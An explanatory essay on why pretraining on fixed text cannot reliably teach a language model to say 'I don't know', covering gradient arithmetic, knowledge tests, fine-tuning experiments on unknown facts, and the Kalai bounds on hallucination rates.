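# Why Pretraining Cannot Reliably Teach a Language Model What It Knows

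## How pretraining works and what it means for a model to know a fact

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely continuations, one small piece at a time. Developers train it in stages. In the first and largest, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous fixed collection, and it learns most of what it can later state from memory. No model learns every fact this way. A reliable assistant says "I don't know" when it lacks a fact, but language models often answer anyway.

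In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the strongest openly available models, for the birthday of their first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that the model gave three different dates in three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. Newer models did no better on a similar question that November. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong expansion when asked what the letters PGGB stand for.

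Such an answer is usually called a hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post about the 2025 paper, defines this as a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Some researchers use a narrower term, confabulation, for the pattern in the birthday case. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* applies it to answers that a model gives without enough knowledge, so the answers are arbitrary and change when someone repeats the question. A model can also give the same wrong answer every time, for instance because its training text repeated a common mistake.

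The birthday question is awkward for training because its best answer differs from model to model. A model should give the date if it has learned it, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

### One training step

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. DeepSeek's models, for example, may split "DEEPSEEK" into D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole passage.

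Suppose a newspaper archive contains the invented line "The botanist Ines Marwood was born on 23 May 1931", and the model has processed it as far as "born on". If "23" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, the model has no useful information about the day, since a blind guess among 31 days would give about 0.03.

The loss on that token is −log p, where log is the natural logarithm and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At p = 0.02 the loss is 3.91. If the model had given "23" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been 0.105, and at a probability of 1 it would have been zero. The average loss over the training text is the cross-entropy loss, and pretraining changes the model to reduce it.

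The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each score changes, and it determines the direction of the update. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the gradient for each token's score is the token's predicted probability, minus 1 if that token came next. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so the score of "23" gets an upward push of 1 − p, and every other token's score gets a downward push equal to that token's probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* that the update is therefore largest where the model is least confident and close to zero where it is already sure. At p = 0.02 the push on "23" is 0.98, and at p = 0.9 it is 0.10.

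If a training step could move the scores directly by the full size of the push, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other thirty days, one step would raise the probability of "23" from 0.02 to about 0.053. A model that started at 0.9 would go to about 0.909. Real training changes the scores only indirectly, by adjusting the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the scores depend on. The training program works out how much each weight contributed to the loss and shifts it slightly, combining the pushes from many tokens in one update. Because the same weights are used for many facts, seeing Marwood's birthday once may have little lasting effect.

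So for a plainly stated fact, the loss is largest where the model does not know it. But a high loss does not always mean that the model is missing a fact. A writer's choice between "large" and "big" can also produce a high loss. Wang and colleagues, who study the same loss in later training, note that a low probability may mark either a gap worth filling or a target that is just noise, and the formula cannot distinguish between the two.

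Taking loss on a fact means including the tokens that state it in this sum, so that the update makes the model more likely to produce them. If a developer leaves the tokens for "23 May 1931" out of the sum, the model still processes them as context for the words that follow, but the update does not train it to produce the date.

If the training text instead reads "When was Ines Marwood born? I don't know.", the token after the question mark is "I", and the arithmetic works as before. Suppose two models both give "I" a probability of 0.01. The first has learned the birthday and gives "23" a probability of 0.9. The second has never seen Marwood's name and spreads its probability over all the days of the month. Both models have a loss of 4.61 on "I", and in both the score of "I" gets an upward push of 0.99. In the first model, the strongest downward push is on "23", the right answer. In the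 second, each day of the month gets a downward push of about 0.03. The step teaches the second model something useful but damages the first. The argument that fixed text cannot teach a model its own limits starts from the fact that the written target is the same whether or not the model knows the answer.

### The corpus and the later stages

The training text, or corpus, is static. Its makers collect, filter and order it before the run begins. *Large Language Models* (Wollowski, 2025), a set of course slides based on a standard textbook, says the text usually comes from Common Crawl, a series of web snapshots that each contain billions of pages. One cleaned version, C4, holds 156 billion tokens of English after filters remove duplicates, computer code and sentences with blocklisted words. Current models need far more. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*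 (Lambert, 2026) gives 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more as typical, and says that laboratories gather and filter 10 to 20 times as much as they use.

"Static" describes the targets, though developers do sometimes change the mixture of sources late in pretraining. The next token in the file after "born on" is "23" whatever the model predicts, and it would have been "23" for a model twice the size or for the same model a month earlier. A fixed target is a written answer that stays the same whatever the model knows.

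Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert compares a base model with an assistant on the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B filled in George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant, gave the name and his years in office, then stopped. The first step in training a model to respond this way is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired with the answers they want, roughly ten thousand for InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for Tülu 3 in 2024, and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is the same −log p, summed over the tokens of the answer, so the target is again fixed regardless of what the model knows, unless someone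 has first tested the model and chosen the answer based on the results.

Reinforcement learning works differently, because the model writes the answers itself. Developers have the model respond to a batch of prompts, score each response, and adjust the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. What the update reinforces therefore depends on what the model currently produces. The score may come from a second model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses, or, for mathematics and code, from checking the final answer or running tests. When the score comes from human preferences, a penalty also keeps the model close to where it started. Lambert thinks these later stages mostly draw out what pretraining has already put into the model, though he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning also teaches new abilities.

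### When a model counts as knowing a fact

We need a test for whether a model knows a fact before we can say that it should abstain when it does not. A single question is a poor test because generation is partly random, so the same model may give the right date once and a wrong one the next time. A better test is to ask many times and in several ways, and to say that the model knows the fact if its chance of answering correctly exceeds some threshold. Only parametric knowledge counts here, meaning what the model can state from its weights alone, without documents or web search.

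*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict form of this test to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact has four questions. Two ask for the fact in the direction the source states it (where did Oasis play their first gig?), and two ask in reverse (who played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?). The model answers each question eight times. It counts as knowing the fact if, for every question, more than half of the answers that a grader can mark right or wrong are right.

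How much rides on such choices is easy to see with the invented botanist. Suppose a model produces these results:

| Question, asked eight times | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| When was Ines Marwood born? | 6 | 0.75 |
| What is Ines Marwood's date of birth? | 5 | 0.625 |
| Which botanist was born on 23 May 1931? | 1 | 0.125 |

With a threshold of 0.5 and only the first two questions, the model counts as knowing the birthday. If the threshold is 0.7, it doesn't, because it scores too low on the second question. It also doesn't if the threshold stays at 0.5 but the third question is added. The result also depends on luck, since a model with exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will get five or more right out of eight attempts about 36% of the time.

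Other researchers use a much weaker standard. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts knowledge as accessible if the model answers any one variant of a question correctly, and finds that the resulting labels stabilize after about ten paraphrases. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defends a similar rule on the ground that a model is very unlikely to guess the right answer by chance when thousands of answers are possible. That argument works for capital cities but is weaker for dates, since thirty independent blind guesses at a birthday include the right day about 8% of the time, and thirty guesses at the month alone almost always include the right month. *Inside-Out* (2025) measures knowledge by degree instead of yes or no, based on whether a scoring method ranks correct answers above plausible wrong ones across the possible wordings.

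The evidence is mixed on whether wording affects a model's measured knowledge. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that a multiple-choice test can mark a model wrong on a fact it knows when the answer's wording is uncommon in its training data. The paper therefore scores each option by its best phrasing. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing natural phrasings with ones close to the source text, and found no significant effect. Their tests compare whole distributions of results, so a model may still recall a particular fact under one wording and miss it under another. The direction of the question made a clear difference. When GPT-5 answered without reasoning first, it recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored if the question followed the source's direction, and 74% if the question reversed it.

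In that result, "stored" means that a fact passed a weaker test than direct recall. Calderon and colleagues call a fact encoded if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the answer appears. The strongest models they tested had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts directly. Letting the models reason first recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts they had failed to recall directly. A model's knowledge boundary, the line between the questions it can answer from its weights and those it cannot, therefore depends partly on the test. Many facts fall clearly on one side under any sensible test, and the disputes concern the ones in between.

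### Calibration, abstention and questions nobody can answer

Calibration means that probabilities match how often outcomes occur. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, it rains on about 30% of the days when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, the probabilities may be the ones it assigns to possible answers or the ones it states in words, and the two need not match. A model can also be calibrated without knowing the answer. If it gives each of the 365 days an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday, it is perfectly calibrated, but it will be wrong 364 times in 365 when it has to name a date.

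Abstention is declining to answer. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), treats it as a range from a flat "I don't know" to partial forms, such as disclaiming knowledge and then offering a guess. The survey also includes refusals based on safety or values, which are separate from missing knowledge. Abstention goes too far when a model declines questions it would have answered correctly, which is called over-abstaining.

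Wen and colleagues separate questions that a particular model cannot answer from questions that no human or model could. One example of the second kind, from the prompts in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), asks what exact integer an unspecified person privately chose yesterday and gives "IDK" as the correct reply. That reply is correct for every model, so anyone can write it into a training text in advance. A newspaper printed Marwood's birthday, however, so whether "I don't know" is the right answer to a question about it depends on what a particular model retained. The person writing the training text cannot tell that from the question.

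## The argument that fixed training text cannot teach a model its own limits

The trouble with Marwood's birthday is one case of a general argument, which has three premises.

1. When someone asks a model for a fact, the right target is the answer if the model knows it, and "I don't know" if it does not.
2. Developers fix the targets in pretraining text before training begins.
3. What a model knows changes during training and differs from one model to another, and nobody can predict it accurately.

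So some targets will be wrong for the model that trains on them. If the text gives an answer that the model does not know, the update trains it to guess, and if the text gives "I don't know" where the model does know the answer, the update trains it to withhold what it knows.

Let K(q, m, t) be 1 if model m knows the answer to question q at time t in its training, and 0 otherwise. The right target depends on K, and therefore on m and t, but the written target depends only on q. If K differs between two models, or between two moments in one model's training, the written target is wrong in at least one of the two cases. How many questions this affects, and how much harm each wrong target does, are empirical matters.

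The argument depends on its third premise more than it seems to. A training file fixes the order of the text as well as the words, so a writer who knew exactly when a model would learn each fact could make every target correct by putting "I don't know" before that moment and the answer after it. A forecast that was right 95% of the time would still give 50,000 wrong targets in a million questions.

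The first premise is unclear in borderline cases, since whether a model knows a fact depends partly on the test. If a model recalls a fact half the time, either target is defensible, but the argument relies only on the clear cases. Hedging in the text doesn't solve the problem, because "I think it was in May 1931" suits a model with a particular degree of confidence, which the writer would also have to predict.

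### Three facts at two points in training

Suppose a model learns early in training that Paris is the capital of France, learns late that Punta Gorda is the capital of the Toledo District in Belize, and never retains Marwood's birthday. A question about each fact appears in its training text a tenth of the way through and again nine tenths of the way through.

| Fact | Point in the run | If the written target is the answer | If the written target is "I don't know" |
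|---|---|---|---|
| Paris (learned soon) | Early | Right: trains the model to give a fact it has | Wrong: trains it to withhold a fact it has |
| Paris | Late | Right, though little remains to learn | Wrong: pushes down an answer that is now nearly certain |
| Punta Gorda (learned late) | Early | Wrong as a reply: trains the model to produce a name it has no grounds for, but also starts to teach the fact | Right: trains it to abstain when it has nothing to recall |
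| Punta Gorda | Late | Right: trains it to recall the fact when asked | Wrong: the same words now train it to withhold |
| Marwood's birthday (never retained) | Early | Wrong: trains it to produce a date it cannot recall | Right: trains it to abstain |
| Marwood's birthday | Late | Wrong: the date still does not stick, though a habit of supplying one might | Right: trains it to abstain |

One target is right throughout for Paris and for the birthday, and a writer with good foresight could choose it, but no single target is right for Punta Gorda at both points. Any of the rows could also be different for another model.

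In the answer column, "wrong" means only that the target is a bad example of how to reply when the model doesn't know the fact. The statement that Punta Gorda is the capital of the district is true, and a model learns this fact by training on it. One update may teach both the fact and the habit of answering without knowing, and the text doesn't show which the model will learn.

The size of the updates adds to the problem. Suppose a model knows four out of every five answers in a set of questions, and each known answer produces a push of 0.10 and each unknown one a push of 0.98, as in the earlier example. Averaged over the set, the known answers contribute 0.08 per question and the unknown ones 0.196, so about 71% of the total push comes from the fifth of the answers that the model does not know.

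### Learning facts from documents and labelling only the questions

Most pretraining text states facts without anyone asking for them. The first premise does not apply to an encyclopedia entry, for example, because the entry does not answer a question. A developer might therefore let the model learn facts from articles and use questions only to teach it when to answer.

The labels on the questions go out of date as training continues. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pauses the run, tests the model on 1,000 questions and finds that it can answer 600. The developer labels those 600 with their answers and the other 400 with "I don't know". The model then trains on more documents, learns 150 of the missing answers and forgets 30 of those it knew. Now 180 of the labels are wrong, and 150 of them train the model to say "I don't know" when it knows the answer. The faster the model learns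 from the documents, the faster the "I don't know" labels go out of date.

Using each label only once, straight after the test, does not fully solve this. A model trained to say "I don't know" could learn a general rule to abstain when it has nothing to recall, which would still be useful after it learned the fact. But it could instead learn to associate those words with that one question, which could lead it to keep abstaining even once it knew the answer.

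The developer could also hold back all the questions until the model has trained on all the documents. By then the model's knowledge has nearly stopped changing, so the labels can stay accurate. But the labels come from testing a trained model, so they are no longer fixed targets in the sense of the second premise, and the training has in effect become fine-tuning. Testing and relabelling throughout the run also abandons the second premise.

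Some researchers train a model on documents first so that it already knows the facts in the answers used for fine-tuning. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which compares ways of matching fine-tuning answers to what a model already knows, describes work by Liu and colleagues (2025) that adds the relevant facts through further pretraining before supervised fine-tuning. This approach still depends on the model retaining those facts.

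### Where the argument came from

The argument began as a point about imitation. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) lists several writers who had suggested that training a model on facts it doesn't know might teach it to hallucinate. The earliest it lists is Leo Gao, in 2021.

In imitation learning, a program learns by copying a human demonstrator, who may have known something the program cannot see. If h is this hidden information and x is the action, the best the program can do is match the overall probability of each action, P(x) = Σ P(x | h) P(h), where the sum runs over all possible values of h. Drawing an action from that distribution gives the same results as picking a value of h at random, using the probabilities the program assigns, and then acting as if the program had observed it. For example, if the demonstrator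 looks up Marwood's birthday and states it without hedging, the program learns to pick a date and state it without hedging too.

If the program instead knows more than the demonstrator, it learns to copy checks and admissions of ignorance that it doesn't need. This happens because imitation teaches the program a person's level of confidence without the knowledge that justified it.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led the development of ChatGPT, applied this argument to language models in a public lecture at Berkeley on 19 April 2023 (Berkeley News, *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful*). According to The Decoder, Schulman pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from it. If the graph contains the genre of *Star Wars*, training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when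 asked for the genre teaches it to report what is in the graph. But if the graph lacks the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to give the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer without knowing.

Schulman thought the same would happen when developers train a small model on a larger one's answers, because the small model has fewer facts to draw on. He also thought that written examples could teach a model how to express uncertainty, such as by admitting an error or challenging a premise, but not when to do so.

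The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applies the argument only to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge. He excludes writing a story and summarizing a supplied text, where the facts are in the prompt. When a model doesn't know the answer to a knowledge question, he says, supervised training may make it memorize that question and answer, which is harmless but not very useful. Or the model may generalize and learn to make things up.

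Goldberg also noticed that copying another model produces both kinds of error. A model trained on GPT's answers learns to make up an answer when GPT knew a fact that it doesn't, and to abstain when it knows a fact that GPT didn't. He says a writer can teach a model to refuse whole categories of questions, such as those about people, but calls this a weak proxy for abstaining when the model doesn't know.

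Goldberg's claim that the argument "provably holds" is too strong. We can prove that a fixed answer is sometimes the wrong target, but not that the model will learn a general habit of guessing from such targets. Goldberg himself notes that it might simply memorize the question-answer pair instead.

Schulman and Goldberg were discussing models that had already finished pretraining, but the argument is stronger for pretraining itself. In principle, someone could test a pretrained model before writing its fine-tuning answers. At the start of pretraining, the model has no knowledge to test, and every fact is new to it when it first appears.

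The argument is weaker for pretraining than for fine-tuning in other ways. A developer can drop an unfamiliar answer from a fine-tuning set and lose little, because the set is meant to teach behavior. Pretraining is meant largely to teach facts, and a developer who dropped every fact the model did not yet know would have none left to teach. Most of the corpus also does not show anyone answering a question. The model learns that questions call for answers mainly from forums, quizzes and similar pages. The imitation problem applies fully to those pages, because people who don't know the answer to a forum question usually don't reply. But a base model does not reliably answer questions anyway, and later training may change any habit it has picked up.

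### Objections from Goldberg's readers

Two commenters on Goldberg's essay raised good objections. KastanDay pointed out that Schulman's picture seems to assume that fine-tuning leaves the stored facts unchanged. If training updates all the weights, it can add the missing fact to the graph, much as pretraining does, and nobody thinks pretraining teaches a model to lie. rama100 applied this to the film example. Training on "Solo" makes the model more likely to answer "Solo" the next time someone asks, which is what the developer wanted.

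The objection is right that the model can learn the fact, but the model may also learn other things from the same training. When Gekhman and colleagues updated every weight in their model, it eventually learned all the new answers it trained on but got worse at other questions.

The other objection, from a reader called eminorhan, was that the evidence showed the opposite. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) has a chart in which models hallucinate less after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning. Schulman co-authored the paper, which introduced InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant.

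The reader was right about the chart. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), a company summary of the same work, reports that InstructGPT made up facts less often than GPT-3, the base model it came from. The scores that OpenAI published, combined across three sizes of model, also include the supervised stage:

| Measure | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT, after reinforcement learning |
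|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on customers' prompts (lower is better) | 0.414 | 0.078 | 0.172 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |

But the hallucination rate in the InstructGPT paper counts cases where a model made up information in closed-domain tasks such as summarization, where the prompt supplies the facts. Goldberg had excluded those tasks from his argument. A model can learn to stick to a document without learning anything about the limits of its own memory, so the rate does not measure whether a model knows those limits.

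TruthfulQA is more relevant, and reinforcement learning does better on it. In the paper's automatic scores for the largest models, using a plain question-and-answer prompt, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of true replies from GPT-3's 28.4% to 51.5%, but the share that were both true and informative rose only from 25.1% to 27.1%. Nearly all the gain came from replies that avoided falsehoods by saying little. InstructGPT, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, reached 68.9% on the combined measure, though according to the paper's acknowledgements, automatic scoring overstated the gains from reinforcement learning. TruthfulQA is still an imperfect test here because it checks whether models repeat popular myths, which is a different failure from inventing a date.

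The hallucination rate may be higher after reinforcement learning because of the training scores. The people who ranked responses for training were instructed to put helpfulness above truthfulness, so a model can earn a good score with a reply that looks helpful and adds details.

A reader called tomatopuree replied that the chart hides differences between model sizes. Citing plots in the paper's appendix, tomatopuree said that supervised fine-tuning did better on hallucination only for the largest model, and by less than reinforcement learning's advantage on other measures, such as suitability for a customer assistant. The chart does combine the sizes, but its numbers are hard to reconcile with the rest of the reply. The combined hallucination rates, 0.172 and 0.078, differ by 9.4 percentage points. If the three sizes had equal shares of the data and only the largest showed an advantage,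 the gap for that model would have to be at least 28 points. Yet OpenAI's combined figures give reinforcement learning an advantage of only 2.2 points on suitability. The reply could still hold if the mix of model sizes differed between the two methods. A better reason to discount the chart is what the outputs measured.

### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to guess?

Gekhman and colleagues ran the best-known test. They gave PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, short factual questions drawn from Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded a company. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they collected the model's most likely answer and sixteen random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

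They sorted the facts into four groups. For a "HighlyKnown" fact, the model's most likely answer was right with every set of examples. For a "MaybeKnown" fact, it was right with only some of them. For a "WeaklyKnown" fact, the most likely answer was never right, but some randomly sampled answers were. For an "Unknown" fact, all 170 answers were wrong. About 36% of the facts were Unknown.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions with correct answers, varying the share of Unknown facts. They tested it on facts about other people and places, so it had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. They measured accuracy at the best stopping point, usually after five to ten passes through the data, and again after fifty passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for training sets made up entirely of one kind of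 fact.

| Facts in the fine-tuning set | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown test questions, stopped early | HighlyKnown test questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After fifty passes on Unknown facts, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong. Accuracy fell late in training because the model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When the researchers stopped training early on mixed sets, removing the Unknown facts made almost no difference.

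They also fitted a formula to the results, accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3a − 8.3b, where a is the share of the fine-tuning set made up of Known facts whose answers the model has learned to reproduce, and b is the same share for Unknown facts. In a set that is half Unknown, learning all the Unknown answers should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points between early stopping and fifty passes, from 43.0% to 38.8%. The pattern held, with smaller effects, for kinds of question that the fine-tuning set did not contain; for example, learning where unfamiliar places are made the model worse at saying who founded a company.

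This is good evidence of harm, at least for one model, but weaker evidence that the model learned to guess. Unless the researchers added "I don't know" to the training answers, the model answered every test question, so the experiment could not show it abstaining less. Accuracy could have fallen because the model learned to answer without using what it knew, or because training on new facts damaged its memory of old ones. Gekhman and colleagues favor the first explanation but acknowledge that their definition of hallucination includes forgetting.

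Later work examines the other possibility. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) rebuilds the experiment with only HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, and tracks new learning separately from accuracy on known facts held out of training. It calls the drop in that accuracy factual forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding, that learning new facts makes the words of the new answers more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned "Hubbard County" as an answer might produce it for the wrong place. Neither process teaches the model that guessing is generally acceptable. If they account for most of the damage, the Gekhman result supports Schulman's warning about fine-tuning on new facts but not his explanation.

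According to *Stick to What You Know*, controlled studies have found that training a model on facts it doesn't know increases hallucination in short answers, in long passages and at the level of single claims in instruction data. Gekhman and colleagues say that Meta took such findings into account for Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

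It is unclear how far this applies to pretraining. The worst damage came after fifty passes through a small set of questions, whereas a pretraining run usually goes through most of its text once or a few times, with common facts recurring in different wording. That repetition may protect those facts, but the experiment did not test this.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested guessing more directly in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They proposed that a model cannot easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, but can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. The model would then guess a typical answer whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

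"Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate" reports fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from Meta, on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one version of the training data, the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were always B or C, half each. A model that cannot tell which option is right gets its lowest average loss in the first version by giving each letter equal probability, for a loss of log 4, or 1.39. In the second, it does so by splitting its probability evenly between B and C, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69. As the test questions became less familiar, each model's predictions moved toward the pattern in its unfamiliar training examples. On familiar questions, both models still favored the right letter.

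The researchers then turned to trivia questions with short written answers. They judged how familiar a question was by sampling twelve answers from the base model and counting the wrong ones. They trained three models on the same questions with different labels:

- **Correct answers throughout.** As the test questions became less familiar, the model gave more and more wrong answers.
- **"I don't know" on the unfamiliar questions.** The model mostly answered familiar questions correctly and increasingly said "I don't know" to unfamiliar ones.
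- **The same number of "I don't know" labels, placed without regard to familiarity.** The model's use of "I don't know" did not vary with how familiar the question was.

Gekhman and colleagues tried the second kind of labelling on a training set in which half the facts were Unknown. Out of every 100 test questions, the model trained on correct answers for both halves got 43 right and 57 wrong when stopped early. The model trained to say "I don't know" to the Unknown half got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined to answer 41. That is about 35 fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 61.8%, and remained at that level after fifty passes through the training data. But the researchers could assign these labels only because they had first tested the model on every fact.

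Kang's third set of labels is the closest of these to a fixed training text written by someone with no idea what the model knows. If 40% of the questions are randomly labeled "I don't know", the model minimizes its loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.4 on every question, familiar or not, so it learns how often to abstain but not on which questions. Most writers would do better than chance, since they can guess that a model is more likely to know the capital of France than a minor botanist's birthday. A real training file would therefore fall between random labels and labels based on testing the model, depending on how well its writers could predict what the model would know.

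## What pretraining does teach a model about its own uncertainty

A base model may already carry information about what it knows, although the argument so far has assumed that only testing can reveal what a model doesn't know. If it does carry this information, developers might not have to put "I don't know" in exactly the right places, because the model could work out where those are.

A model that never learned Marwood's birthday could spread its probability thinly over the days of the year, have internal activity that marks her name as unfamiliar, or write "I don't know". It can do any one of these without the others. A model that spreads its probability thinly still produces a date whenever someone samples an answer, and a model that internally marks the name as unfamiliar may not use that information when it answers. Pretraining directly shapes only the probabilities, since the loss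 is lowest when they match the text.

### Recognizing a true statement and producing one

Kalai and colleagues proved in 2025 that a base model with sensible probabilities will still make errors, even if its training text contains none. Their proof compares writing with a yes-or-no problem they call Is-It-Valid. Take all the plausible texts of some kind and divide them into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Then build a test in which half the examples come from the training text, which is all valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model acts as the classifier. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise it counts as an error. The theorem is:

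err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof starts with the test, which is half valid text and half errors, so 2 × err_iiv equals the share of training text below the threshold plus the share of errors above it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model produces these errors at least as often as their share of all errors. The model's own output falls below the threshold about as often as the training text does, to within δ. Valid texts below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, since there are at most |V| of them, each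 with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

Suppose the only question is Marwood's birthday, and a model that has never seen her name gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The threshold is 1/364, so every date falls below it and the classifier rejects them all. It correctly rejects the wrong dates but also rejects the true one, which makes err_iiv 0.5. Because no date is above the threshold, neither the model's output nor the training text has any probability there, and δ is zero. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

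Missing facts are only one source of such errors. Kalai and colleagues also consider a trigram model, an old design that picks each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", it cannot use the "She" or "He" that began the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it gets at least half of these sentences wrong, and more training text would not help. Kalai and colleagues put letter-counting errors in the same group. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

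### Why training keeps the miscalibration small

The theorem is weak if δ is large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a large δ would mean the loss was still easy to reduce.

Suppose 50% of a model's output lies above the threshold but only 40% of the training text does. We can multiply all the probabilities above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. At s = 1, the loss rises with s at a rate of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, so lowering s reduces the loss until s reaches two thirds, where both shares are 40%. In general, the steepness of the loss at s = 1 equals δ. If a model is flexible enough to make this simple adjustment, training should already have made it.

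Calibration in this theorem differs from the everyday sense of the word. If a model correctly judged that its best guess at a birthday had a 1 in 365 chance of being right and therefore said "I don't know", most people would call it well calibrated. But if the training text usually gives a date at that point, the same model has a large δ, because its output no longer resembles the text. So the theorem does not mean that a model that judges its own uncertainty accurately has to make things up.

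### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many errors to expect on facts like birthdays. The supplement to their 2026 paper defines the missing mass as the probability that a new example is not in the sample. Turing's estimate of it is the share of the sample that occurs exactly once. If we remove one birthday notice at random from an archive, its subject is new to the rest of the archive exactly when that person appears only once. The share of such notices therefore approximates the chance that the next notice will be about someone new.

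In their model of arbitrary facts, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The training text has N examples, each with either the correct answer or "I don't know". If sr is the number of questions answered exactly once, divided by N, then with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Kalai and colleagues summarize this by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, we should expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The corrections matter for small corpora. With 364 wrong dates per person, a singleton rate of 20% and a δ of zero, the guaranteed minimum is:

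| Birthday examples in the training text | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | None |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% |

The 20% is a share of mentions, not people. If an archive mentions 200 people once and 800 people ten times each, a fifth of the people appear once, but they account for only 200 of 8,200 mentions, or 2.4%. The error rate likewise applies to users who ask about people in proportion to how often the text mentions them, and it would be higher for users who mostly ask about obscure people.

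The theorem holds even for a model that remembers everything it has seen, so it doesn't imply that the model gets the once-mentioned birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is no more than about sr, so the bound is close to the best possible. An ideal learner would know Marwood's birthday after one newspaper notice, and its errors would come from people the corpus never covers. Real models also forget facts they have seen once, so their error rates may be higher than the bound.

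### Why "I don't know" in the corpus does not remove the errors

In this theorem, "I don't know" always counts as a valid reply, and the training text can contain any number of abstentions. Suppose the reply to a birthday question in the text is the date 60% of the time and "I don't know" the other 40%, whoever the question is about. For a person the corpus never covers, the model minimizes its average loss by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 and spreading the other 0.6 evenly over the 365 dates. It then gives a wrong date 59.8% of the time.

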